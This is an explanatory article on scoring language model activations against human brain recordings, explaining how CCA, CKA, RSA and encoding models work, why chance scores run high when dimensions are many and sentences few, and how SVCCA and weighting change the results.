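# Comparing language models with human brain recordings: what canonical correlation and CKA scores can and cannot show

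## What is being compared when a language model is scored against a brain?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words from their context. As it processes a sentence, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. When a person reads the same sentence, a scanner or electrodes can record part of the brain's response. Researchers were relating text to brain recordings by 2008, when Tom Mitchell and colleagues predicted brain images for 60 nouns from statistics about which words occur together. Later studies used language models instead of those statistics. Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, surveyed more than 30 studies, which together used ten datasets and eight measures of fit.

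An alignment score is any number that measures how similar a model's activations are to brain recordings made with the same stimuli. Many researchers take a high score as a sign that model and brain carry out similar computations, but others doubt this. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports alignment for people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but concludes that it is less informative about shared mechanisms than researchers had assumed. Researchers disagree partly about what the score measures, which depends on the two matrices being compared and the rule for comparing them.

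### Two matrices with the same rows

The first matrix, X, holds the model's activations, and the second, Y, holds the brain recordings. Both have n rows, one for each stimulus, so row 17 of X and row 17 of Y belong to the same sentence. X has p columns, one for each dimension of the model's activations, and Y has q columns, one for each recorded channel. Nobody knows which column of X, if any, corresponds to which column of Y, and the scores differ mainly in how they deal with this.

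Many of these studies use a dataset from Pereira, Lou and colleagues' *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (2018). It contains functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which track neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. In two of the experiments, people read short passages. One experiment has 96 passages of four sentences each, spread over 24 topics. The musical instruments topic, for example, has passages about the clarinet, the accordion, the piano and the violin. The other experiment has 72 passages of three or four sentences on 24 unrelated topics. Together they contain 627 sentences. Participants saw each sentence for four seconds, followed by four seconds of rest, and went through all the passages three times.

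Blood oxygen rises and falls over several seconds, and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so no image cleanly captured the response to one sentence. Pereira and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that assumes a standard shape for the blood response and estimates how strongly each sentence drove it in each voxel, a cube two millimetres across. This gives one number per sentence per voxel. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) estimated the responses in much the same way and averaged them over the three readings to reduce noise.

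Each participant has roughly 50,000 voxels of grey matter. Kauf and colleagues kept only those in the language network, the frontal and temporal brain regions that respond selectively to language. They located this network in each person with a separate task. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same data, describes the task. Participants read sentences and lists of nonwords such as "blork", and the analysts look for voxels that respond more to the sentences. Within broad areas where most people show this effect, the top 10% of voxels count as the language network.

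That leaves about 1,355 voxels per person. Kauf and colleagues put the participants' voxels side by side, which gives a Y of 384 × 12,195 for the nine people in the larger experiment and 243 × 8,121 for the six people in the smaller one. Only five people took part in both, so only their data can form a single matrix with all 627 rows. Kauf and colleagues scored the two experiments separately and then averaged the scores, although the literature treats the 627 sentences as one benchmark.

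For X, Kauf and colleagues used GPT2-xl, a model from OpenAI with 48 layers. Each layer produces 1,600 numbers for every token, which is a word or piece of a word, so a twelve-word sentence yields at least a dozen sets of 1,600 numbers, but X has room for only one. They took the set for the sentence's last token, the full stop. GPT2-xl processes text from left to right, so the activations at that position can reflect the whole sentence. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, instead added up the activations of all the tokens and found that this generally did as well or better. In an untrained GPT2-xl, however, each token's activations have a positive average, so the sum grows with the number of words and X ends up containing information about sentence length. The analyst also has to decide whether to give the model the earlier sentences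 of the passage as context, which the human readers had.

For one layer, X is therefore a 384 × 1,600 matrix. Each layer has its own X, and researchers usually score every layer and report the best. X and Y both have far more columns than rows, even when each participant has a separate Y.

### How the recording method shapes Y

fMRI locates activity to within millimetres but blurs it over three to six seconds, according to the survey by Abdou (2022), *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes in direct contact with the surface of the brain. It has fine resolution in both space and time and a strong signal relative to the noise, but it requires surgery, so the participants are patients and doctors choose where the electrodes go. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, with accurate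 timing and fairly good spatial resolution. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records from the scalp, has similar timing but can only place activity to within centimetres. MEG helmets usually carry around 300 sensors, and EEG caps anything from a few dozen electrodes to 256.

Timing matters because the brain processes words quickly. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) traces the response to a written word from the visual cortex at about 100 milliseconds to temporal and frontal regions between 150 and 500 milliseconds. fMRI captures that entire sequence in a single image.

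The fast methods also allow one row per word. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *The "Podcast" ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, recorded nine epilepsy patients during a 30-minute story and cut the signal into a window from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it. Every electrode then supplies a separate column of data for each time lag in the window, so the analyst partly decides how large q is. Some typical sizes:

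| Recording | One row is | n | q | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | a sentence | 384 | 12,195 voxels (9 people) | Kauf and colleagues |
| fMRI, reading passages | a sentence | 243 | 8,121 voxels (6 people) | Kauf and colleagues |
| fMRI, listening to eight stories | a two-second scan | 1,317 | 60 regions (5 people) | Feghhi and colleagues |
| ECoG, reading 52 sentences | a word | 416 | 97 electrodes (5 people) | Feghhi and colleagues |
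| ECoG, listening to one story | a word | over 5,000 | 1,330 electrodes (9 people) | Zada and colleagues |

A large n can mislead when neighbouring rows are similar. The 1,317 scans in the story dataset come from only eight stories, with a scan every two seconds. The blood response to one word is still under way a scan or two later, the topic carries over from sentence to sentence, and the listener's alertness changes slowly. Neighbouring rows of Y therefore resemble each other almost whatever the words are. Neighbouring rows of X do too, since the model's activations at one word depend on the words before it. Two matrices that both change slowly can match to some degree without having anything else in common. The passage data have the same problem, since four consecutive sentences are all about the accordion. For this reason, Pereira and colleagues counted passages instead of sentences when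 they tested the significance of one of their results.

### Three families of score

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that are as strongly correlated as possible across the stimuli. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations within these pairs are the canonical correlations, ordered from largest to smallest, and analysts usually average them or their squares into one number. Swapping X and Y doesn't change the result.

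Another approach compares the similarities between stimuli instead of matching columns. For each system, the analyst builds a table of how similar every stimulus is to every other one, which for 384 sentences means 73,536 pairs. For example, the model's activations for a clarinet sentence may be close to those for an accordion sentence and far from those for a sentence about a hurricane, and the analyst checks whether the voxel responses show the same pattern. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fills the two tables with distances and correlates them, often by rank order. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses products of activation patterns instead of distances and gives a number from 0 to 1. Both tables are n × n, so X and Y can have different numbers of columns, here 1,600 and 12,195.

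An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's activations, and researchers score it on held-out data. On the Pereira data, Kauf and colleagues fitted a separate regression for every voxel, with the 1,600 activations as predictors. With so many predictors and only about 300 sentences, a regression can reproduce the training responses exactly, including the noise, so its fit to those sentences is not useful evidence. They therefore used cross-validation. They fitted the regression on 80% of the sentences, predicted the responses to the other 20%, and correlated the predictions with the recorded responses, repeating this until every sentence had been held out once. Each person's score is the median over voxels. Pereira and colleagues did the reverse, building a decoder that predicts a numerical representation of a sentence's meaning from the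 voxels.

Cross-validation scores depend on how the data are split. If an analyst shuffles the sentences first, many in the held-out 20% will have neighbours from the same passage in the training set, and the regression can exploit the resemblance between neighbours without using any linguistic information. Feghhi and colleagues tested this with predictors that encode no linguistic information, only which passage a sentence belongs to and which sentences are near it. On shuffled splits of the Pereira data, these predictors beat GPT2-xl. A contiguous split avoids this problem by holding out whole passages or stories.

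Encoding studies usually also correct for noise. A person who reads the same sentence twice produces two different recordings, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest score possible given how reliable the recordings are. Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, describe estimating it by sampling the same participant twice. Kauf and colleagues instead predicted each person's voxels from other people's voxels, extrapolated to an infinitely large pool of people, and got a correlation of 0.32. Hosseini and colleagues divide by that figure, so a raw correlation of 0.16 becomes a score of 0.5.

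The two ceilings measure different things. Sampling one person twice measures how consistent that person's brain responses are, while predicting one person from others measures what people's responses have in common. A regression fitted to one individual can pick up things that others do not share, which may be why a model can exceed the ceiling based on other people. Kauf and colleagues report raw correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 for the original sentences across four versions of their analysis, and the highest is above the 0.32 ceiling. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that how to compute a noise ceiling is still an open issue.

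Analysts often shrink the matrices before applying any of these scores, usually with principal components. Each row of X can be treated as a point in a space with 1,600 axes, so the sentences form a cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, the second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on. A modest number of directions usually accounts for most of the spread, so the analyst keeps those and drops the rest.

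### Rotated and stretched clouds

If the cloud had only two axes, a few hundred sentences could be plotted as dots on a sheet of paper. Three of them might be A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2). We can make two altered copies of this plot, one with the whole cloud rotated by 90 degrees and the other with the cloud stretched to four times its width but kept at the same height.

| | A to B | A to C | B to C |
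|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Rotated | 1 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Stretched | 4 | 2 | 4.47 |

Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, but after stretching, A is closer to C than to B, when before it was closer to B. RSA and CKA depend on how the stimuli lie relative to one another, so they give a perfect score when comparing the original with its rotated copy and a lower one when comparing it with its stretched copy. CCA gives a perfect score in both cases because it can cut the weight on the stretched axis to a quarter and recover the same sums.

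A score is invariant to a change in the data if the change leaves the score the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that a score therefore cannot distinguish representations that differ only by its invariances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that CCA is invariant to any invertible linear transformation, meaning any combination of rotations and stretches that does not flatten the cloud of data points. CKA is invariant only to rotation and to scaling the whole cloud evenly, and *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same two invariances for RSA. In regression without a penalty on large weights, stretching the predictors does not change the score, because the weights adjust, but mixing the voxels being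 predicted does. With such a penalty, which many encoding models use, stretching the predictors also changes the score.

Researchers disagree about whether a stretch should count as a difference. Maithra Raghu and colleagues, who compared neural networks with a form of CCA in 2017, held that it should not, because the next layer of a network can undo it by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar large principal components. In their view, a score that ignores scale therefore leaves out real information about the networks.

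Neither argument fully applies to brain recordings. How strongly a voxel responds depends partly on the blood vessels around it, which is a reason to disregard the scale of individual voxels. But as Kornblith and colleagues point out, a score that is invariant both to rotation and to rescaling each column separately is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, so it cannot detect stretching in any direction. A common compromise is to standardise each column to the same variance before scoring. This removes differences in voxel scale, but rotating the data before standardising can then change the score.

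How similar X and Y are therefore depends on the score used. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) formalizes this by treating similarity as relative to the set of transformations that the comparison may use. Two representations that differ under a strict comparison can be identical under a more flexible one. A flexible comparison can become uninformative when stimuli are few. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with CCA's invariance cannot tell two matrices apart once each has as many independent columns as rows. With 384 sentences as rows, GPT2-xl's 1,600 dimensions and the 12,195 voxels are both well past that point.

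## How does canonical correlation analysis produce a score, and how high is it for unrelated data?

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. The analyst first centres the data by subtracting each column's average from that column. A set of p weights, one for each model dimension, then combines the columns of X into a single column of n numbers, and a set of q weights does the same for Y. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between these two columns that any choice of weights can produce.

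Each later canonical correlation is the highest possible between new weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already found for the same matrix. The search ends when the matrix with fewer columns has no directions left, so the number of canonical correlations is the smaller of p and q. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, prove that each weighted sum found for X is also uncorrelated with every one found for Y except its partner. The linear relationship between two matrices of any width can therefore be described as a list of separate pairs of weighted sums.

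A made-up case with four sentences, two model dimensions and two voxels is small enough to work by hand.

| Sentence | Model dimension 1 | Model dimension 2 | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

No single model dimension correlates with a single voxel at more than 0.71. But subtracting dimension 2 from dimension 1 gives (0, 2, −2, 0), and subtracting voxel 2 from voxel 1 gives (0, 1, −1, 0). These are proportional, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The second pair of weighted sums is (2, 0, 0, −2) for the model and (2, −1, −1, 0) for the voxels, with a correlation of 0.58.

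### Angles between subspaces

In practice a formula replaces the search. The squared canonical correlations are the eigenvalues of the matrix

(XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY (YᵀY)⁻¹ YᵀX

where an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. XᵀX describes how the model dimensions vary together, YᵀY does this for the voxels, and XᵀY describes how dimensions vary with voxels. The two inverses cancel the scales and correlations inside each matrix, which is why stretching or mixing the columns of X or Y makes no difference to CCA.

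Geometrically, each centred column is an arrow from the origin in a space with n axes, one for each stimulus. The weighted sums of X's columns fill a flat region of this space, a subspace with up to p dimensions, and the weighted sums of Y's columns fill another with up to q. The correlation between two centred columns is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so the first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between any arrow in X's subspace and any arrow in Y's. It is 1 if the subspaces share a direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

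This picture also explains the eigenvalues. Projecting an arrow u from a canonical pair perpendicularly onto Y's subspace gives its partner v multiplied by the canonical correlation c. Projecting that result back onto X's subspace gives u multiplied by c², so c² is an eigenvalue of the two projections combined.

CCA depends on the data only through these two subspaces, so their dimensions strongly affect the score. In the four-sentence example, the four numbers in each centred column sum to zero, so every column lies in the same three-dimensional space. The columns of X span a plane in that space, and so do the columns of Y. Two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share at least a line, so the first canonical correlation would have been 1 with almost any other numbers in the table.

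### From a list of correlations to one score

To get a single score, analysts usually take the mean of the canonical correlations, the mean of their squares, or the largest correlation. In the example, these are 0.79, 0.67 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues examined both means, and Raghu and colleagues used the mean of the unsquared correlations. Some statistics packages report the sum of the squares as Pillai's trace.

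Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation equals the average share of variance explained by a set of regressions. When X has fewer columns than Y, the analyst replaces X's columns with uncorrelated columns of equal variance that span the same subspace, then predicts each of them from Y by ordinary regression. The share of variance explained is computed on the same stimuli used to fit the regressions, so it includes any noise they fit.

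In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues proposed a weighted mean of the canonical correlations that gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of X's activity. A strong correlation in a direction that accounts for little of the activity therefore counts less than an equally strong one in a dominant direction. The weighted mean still uses the same correlations, so any inflation in them carries over to it.

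### Why 627 sentences give a perfect score

Kornblith and colleagues proved a theorem about invariant scores. Let X and Y be two n × p matrices of rank n, meaning that each has n columns none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Let s be a score that compares either of them with a third matrix Z, and suppose that multiplying X by any invertible p × p matrix A leaves the score unchanged. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

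To prove this, we can extend X to a square, invertible matrix X′ by adding p − n rows at the bottom that are orthogonal to the existing rows and linearly independent of one another. We extend Y to Y′ in the same way and let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible because X′ and Y′ are. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation give XA = Y. Since multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the score, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

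Suppose voxel responses to 627 sentences (Z) are compared with GPT2-xl's activations (X) and with a table of random numbers (Y), each with 1,600 columns. Any score that is invariant to invertible linear transformations will be the same for both comparisons. Centring the data lowers the highest possible rank from 627 to 626, but the two scores are still equal.

For CCA the common value is 1. If X has 1,600 columns and there are 627 sentences, a weighted sum of those columns can exactly reproduce any centred list of 627 numbers, including any voxel's responses. Every canonical correlation is then 1, even if the sentences in Y are shuffled. Only one matrix needs to be this wide. A single participant's 1,355 voxels outnumber the 627 sentences, so even one model dimension has a canonical correlation of 1 with them. Of the recordings described in the previous section, only the ECoG data from the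 30-minute story have more rows than GPT2-xl has dimensions.

Some canonical correlations are still 1 when each matrix has fewer than n columns but the two together have more than n. A p-dimensional and a q-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space must overlap in at least p + q − n dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of 1. If an analyst reduces the model and voxel data to 200 dimensions each and uses the 384 sentences of the larger reading experiment, at least 16 canonical correlations will be 1 whatever the data. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, point out that the largest correlation is useless in this situation and call it an open question whether the remaining ones could reveal anything about the true relationship.

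### Chance scores for unrelated data

Analysts therefore have to reduce the number of dimensions before applying CCA. Once p + q is below n, the correlations are no longer forced to 1, but they remain far above zero for unrelated data.

If X consists of random numbers unrelated to Y, the average squared canonical correlation is about p/n or q/n, whichever is larger. A random arrow of length 1 in a space with n axes has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along each axis, and therefore q/n of it inside Y's q-dimensional subspace. X's subspace needs p such arrows to span it, so the squared canonical correlations add up to about pq/n. Dividing by the number of correlations, which is the smaller of p and q, gives the average. Regression overfits in the same way, with q useless predictors explaining about q/n of the variance in the data used to fit them.

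Kenneth Wachter worked out the full spread in 1980. Write a = p/n and b = q/n, with a + b below 1, and let p, q and n grow in fixed proportion. For independent Gaussian data, the histogram of the squared canonical correlations settles into a fixed curve between a lower edge L and an upper edge U:

L = (√(a(1−b)) − √(b(1−a)))²

U = (√(a(1−b)) + √(b(1−a)))²

The height of the curve at a point x between L and U is √((x − L)(U − x)) / (2πm·x(1 − x)), where m is the smaller of a and b. The largest squared correlation is close to U.

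Bykhovskaya and Gorin illustrate the law with random matrices of 100 and 150 dimensions and 500 samples, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. Although the true correlations are all zero, the squared sample correlations range from about 0.01 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.30. The largest sample correlation, before squaring, is about 0.86.

The formula contains only p, q and n. The voxels' variances and their correlations with one another do not affect the result, because an invertible linear transformation can turn any set of linearly independent columns into uncorrelated columns of equal variance without changing the canonical correlations. A component that accounts for a thousandth of the variance in the activations therefore inflates the score as much as one that accounts for half of it.

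The formula gives the following chance values for the reading experiments, with the model and the brain reduced to the same number of dimensions. The 627 sentences are the total from the two experiments.

| Sentences | Dimensions on each side | Mean correlation | Mean squared correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 627 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 627 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
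| 627 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 384 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 384 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 243 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 243 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

A largest canonical correlation of 0.7 between a model and a brain could thus be strong evidence of a relationship or no evidence at all, depending on the number of dimensions and sentences. The score also depends on which summary a study reports. With 627 sentences and 50 dimensions on each side, unrelated data score 0.08 by one summary and 0.54 by another.

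Reducing only the model's dimensions still leaves a high chance score if the recording has many channels. The ECoG study of the 30-minute story has 1,330 electrodes and a little over 5,000 words. The chance value of the mean squared correlation is therefore about 1,330/5,000, or 0.27, whether the analyst keeps 10 model dimensions or 1,000.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that if p and q stay fixed while n grows, the squared correlations of unrelated data fall in proportion to 1/n. With 50 dimensions on each side, a study would need about 20,000 independent sentences to bring the largest chance correlation down to 0.1. At eight seconds per sentence, the pace of the reading experiments, presenting each sentence once would take about 44 hours.

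The inflation also appears in much smaller datasets. Bykhovskaya and Gorin reanalyse a classic ecological dataset relating six soil measurements to the abundance of eight plant species at 45 sites in a limestone grassland. The squared canonical correlations are 0.83, 0.52, 0.36, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04, and the upper edge for unrelated data is 0.53. Only the first exceeds that edge. The second corresponds to a correlation of 0.72 between soil and plants, which chance alone could produce.

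### Testing the largest correlation

The largest squared correlation varies a little from one random sample to the next, and Iain Johnstone showed in 2008 how it varies for independent Gaussian data. After subtracting U and dividing by a scale factor, the analyst gets a number that follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a lopsided bell curve that also describes the largest eigenvalues of many other kinds of random matrix. In Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*, the scale factor is ξ/n^(2/3), where

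ξ³ = U²(1−U)² / √(ab(1−a)(1−b))

With 627 sentences and 50 dimensions a side, U is 0.294 and the scale factor is about 0.011. The 95th percentile of the Tracy–Widom distribution is about 0.98. An analyst testing at the 5% level would therefore reject independence if the largest squared correlation exceeded 0.294 + 0.98 × 0.011, or 0.305. This cutoff is a correlation of 0.55, just above the edge of 0.54. Chance correlations in this setting are high, but they can be corrected for because they are nearly the same every time.

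Neither Wachter's curve nor the test requires Gaussian data. *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations* (Ma and Yang, 2022) derives the Tracy–Widom result from little more than the assumption of finite fourth moments, which rules out only data with very frequent extreme values.

Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, checked a related correction on real data, the daily returns of American industries. The score is an estimate of mutual information computed from all the canonical correlations, and Rice derives exactly how much it overestimates the true value on average. For eight carbon-intensive and four financial industries, this overestimate is 0.0660. When Rice shifted one group of returns in time so that the days no longer matched, the score averaged 0.0653. A test at the 5% level rejected independence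 in 6.1% of these mismatched comparisons.

The theory assumes independent rows. Daily returns roughly satisfy this assumption because one day's return predicts the next day's poorly, but sentences in the same passage are not independent. If the sentences of each passage were exact copies of one another in both X and Y, the 627 sentences would contain no more information than the 168 passages. With 50 dimensions a side, the largest chance correlation would then be about 0.91 instead of 0.54, and an analyst using the cutoff of 0.55 would declare almost any two unrelated matrices to be related. Real sentences are not copies, so the true chance value lies between 0.54 and 0.91, but the formula cannot be used to find out where.

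In the derivation in their review, Bykhovskaya and Gorin rotate the n-dimensional space until Y's subspace lines up with the axes. If X has independent Gaussian rows, the rotation leaves its distribution unchanged, and only Y's dimension matters. So only one of the two matrices needs independent rows. In comparisons of language models with brains, usually neither has them, because neighbouring rows resemble each other in both X and Y.

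Extending the theory to dependent rows has proved hard. Bykhovskaya and Gorin treat dependence between rows in either the shared signal or the noise, but they see no way at present to handle both at once. A brain recording made with continuous text probably has dependence in both the signal and the noise.

### How strong a real signal has to be

Suppose now that a model and a brain do share something, namely one weighted sum of the activations that truly correlates with one weighted sum of the voxels. Bao and colleagues found a threshold for the square of that true correlation:

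√(ab / ((1−a)(1−b)))

If the squared true correlation is below this threshold, the largest sample correlation settles at the upper edge U, as it does for unrelated data. Above the threshold, the largest sample correlation separates from the rest and exceeds U. With 627 sentences and 50 dimensions per side, the threshold is 50/577, or 0.087, which corresponds to a true correlation of 0.29. With the same number of sentences, the true correlation has to exceed 0.44 at 100 dimensions and 0.68 at 200. With 243 sentences and 50 dimensions, it has to exceed 0.51.

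These values are hard to reach with fMRI because noise in the recordings weakens every true correlation between a model and a voxel. CCA can combine many voxels to average out some of the noise, but each additional dimension raises the threshold.

Even when the true correlation is above the threshold, the sample correlation is too high. If the squared true correlation is r, the squared sample correlation approaches r(1 − a + a/r)(1 − b + b/r), which exceeds r unless r is 1. With 50 dimensions a side and 627 sentences, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.57, while unrelated data give 0.54. Bao and colleagues simulated a larger case 1,000 times, with 500 and 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 samples. True squared correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 appeared as about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. A fourth, 0.16, was just below the threshold of 0.17 and appeared as about 0.50, roughly the highest value expected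 from unrelated data.

An analyst can also use the relationship between true and sample values in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from an inflated one. Bykhovskaya and Gorin did this for the weekly returns of 80 American companies whose business follows the economic cycle and 80 whose business does not, over 521 weeks. Three squared correlations exceeded the edge, at 0.89, 0.62 and 0.58, and the correction reduced them to 0.84, 0.43 and 0.34. The strongest signal, which they interpret as the movement of the whole market, barely changed, while the other two fell by about 31% and 41%.

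The threshold applies when a model and a brain share only a few signals. If they shared dozens of weak signals, each below the threshold, the mean squared correlation could rise above its chance value even though the largest correlation stayed at its own chance level. A largest correlation at the chance level therefore does not prove that two systems have nothing in common.

### Unstable weights

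Researchers often look at the CCA weights to learn which model dimensions and which voxels are involved in a match, but the weights are harder to estimate than the correlations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin calculate the angle between the weighted sum that CCA finds and the true one. They use the weighted sums rather than the weights because a voxel's weight depends on the units it is measured in. If p and q are fixed fractions of n, the angle does not shrink to zero however large the dataset becomes.

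For 50 dimensions a side and 627 sentences, their formulas give the following values.

| True correlation | Largest sample correlation | Angle between estimated and true weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 or less | 0.54 | close to 90° |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 44° |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 23° |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 13° |

An angle of 90 degrees means the estimated pattern is unrelated to the true one. Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect a 90-degree angle below the threshold, based on similar problems and their simulations, but they have not proved it. At a true correlation of 0.4, the signal passes the Tracy–Widom test, yet the estimated pattern shares only about half its variance with the true one. Repeating the study with new sentences could produce an equally significant correlation but a rather different set of voxels.

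If the model has few dimensions and the recording has many channels, CCA recovers the model's weighted sum well and the brain's badly. With 5 model dimensions, 200 voxels, 627 sentences and a true correlation of 0.6, the estimated weighted sum is about 10 degrees from the true one for the model and 38 degrees for the brain. A voxel map from such an analysis is therefore less reliable than the accompanying list of model dimensions.

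Near-duplicate columns make the weights even less stable. Neighbouring voxels often respond almost identically, and CCA can give one a large positive weight and the next a large negative weight, making the weighted sum depend on the tiny difference between them. A small change in the recordings then changes the weights a lot. Kornblith and colleagues note that CCA is sensitive in this way whenever some directions in a matrix have far more variance than others. To reduce this sensitivity, singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops the low-variance directions before the analysis. Another option is to penalise large weights.

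## What do regularisation, dimension reduction and held-out testing change?

Dropping low-variance directions and penalising large weights both limit how freely CCA can combine columns. This lowers the scores unrelated data can reach, but also changes which relationships contribute to the score. Held-out testing, which encoding models already use, instead evaluates the fitted weights on new sentences.

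### Keeping the leading components

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared layers of neural networks in two steps. They reduced each layer to its leading principal components, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then ran CCA on those components. The score is the mean of the canonical correlations:

SVCCA score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m) / m

where m is the smaller of the two numbers of components.

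They justify the first step, reducing each layer to its main principal components, with an example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A perfectly and 150 carry useful information that A lacks. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C. If the noise in B has little variance, keeping only the main principal components leaves about 50 dimensions in B and 200 in C. The average correlation is still 1 in both comparisons, because the sum is divided by the smaller layer's number of dimensions, so an analyst also has to report how many components each layer keeps.

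SVCCA assumes that directions with little variance are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues found some support for this in their own networks, where 25 directions chosen by SVCCA gave almost the same accuracy as all 512 units of a layer. But in a brain recording, noise can be among the largest sources of variance. Head movement and slow scanner drift affect thousands of voxels at once, so they can appear in the leading components.

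### A different null baseline for every layer

The 99% rule fixes the share of variance kept and lets the number of components vary. Suppose each principal component of a layer has a fixed fraction of the previous one's variance. The table compares three such layers with a recording reduced to 50 dimensions, using 627 independent sentences and the chance formulas from the previous section.

| Each component's variance, relative to the one before | Components kept | Chance mean squared correlation | Chance largest correlation |
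|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 90 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 98% | 228 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

If variance falls off more slowly across components in late layers than in early ones, late layers will look more brain-like even when no layer is related to the brain recordings. The same applies to comparisons between models. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the same number of components everywhere, or by comparing each layer's score with its own null baseline.

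The rule is also ambiguous. Raghu and colleagues refer to 99% of the variance in their main text, but the formula in their appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Square roots fall off more slowly, so the formula keeps more components. In the 95% row it keeps 180 instead of 90, and the mean squared correlation expected by chance doubles to 0.29.

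Noise in the brain recordings makes this problem worse because it spreads variance over many directions. In the extreme case of equal variance in all 626 directions available to 627 centred sentences, the rule keeps 620 of them. At least 44 of the 50 canonical correlations with a 50-dimensional model would then be exactly 1. Real recordings are less extreme, but the noisier they are, the closer they come to this case.

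Even with plenty of data, SVCCA scores rarely span the full range from 0 to 1. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, applied the 99% rule to a language model and to networks trained to predict labels, such as the part of speech of the next word. For an upper reference point, they compared two language models with the same design and training data but different random starting points, and the score was only about 0.64. For a lower reference point, they trained the label networks on shuffled labels, and the scores stayed above zero. The network trained on real topic labels scored below the one trained on shuffled topic labels.

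Overfitting cannot explain that floor. The comparison used 191,000 tokens, so even with 1,000 dimensions on each side, the mean squared correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.005. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the linguistic structure of the input shapes the networks' activations even when the labels are random. Two systems that process the same text can therefore score above zero without having learned the same task.

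### Weighting the correlations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the canonical correlations but replaced the plain mean with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the weighted sum of X's columns in the i-th canonical pair, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. Projection-weighted CCA is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

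score = Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

The weight αᵢ is large when hᵢ accounts for much of X's activity. In the four-sentence example from the previous section, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.58 and the weights are equal, so the score is the plain mean, 0.79. If we stretch the model's activations threefold along the direction of the weaker pair, that pair gets three times the weight of the other. The score falls to 0.68, while the plain mean stays at 0.79.

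Morcos and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which two networks shared some dimensions and had only noise in the rest. As the proportion of noise dimensions grew, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted mean changed little.

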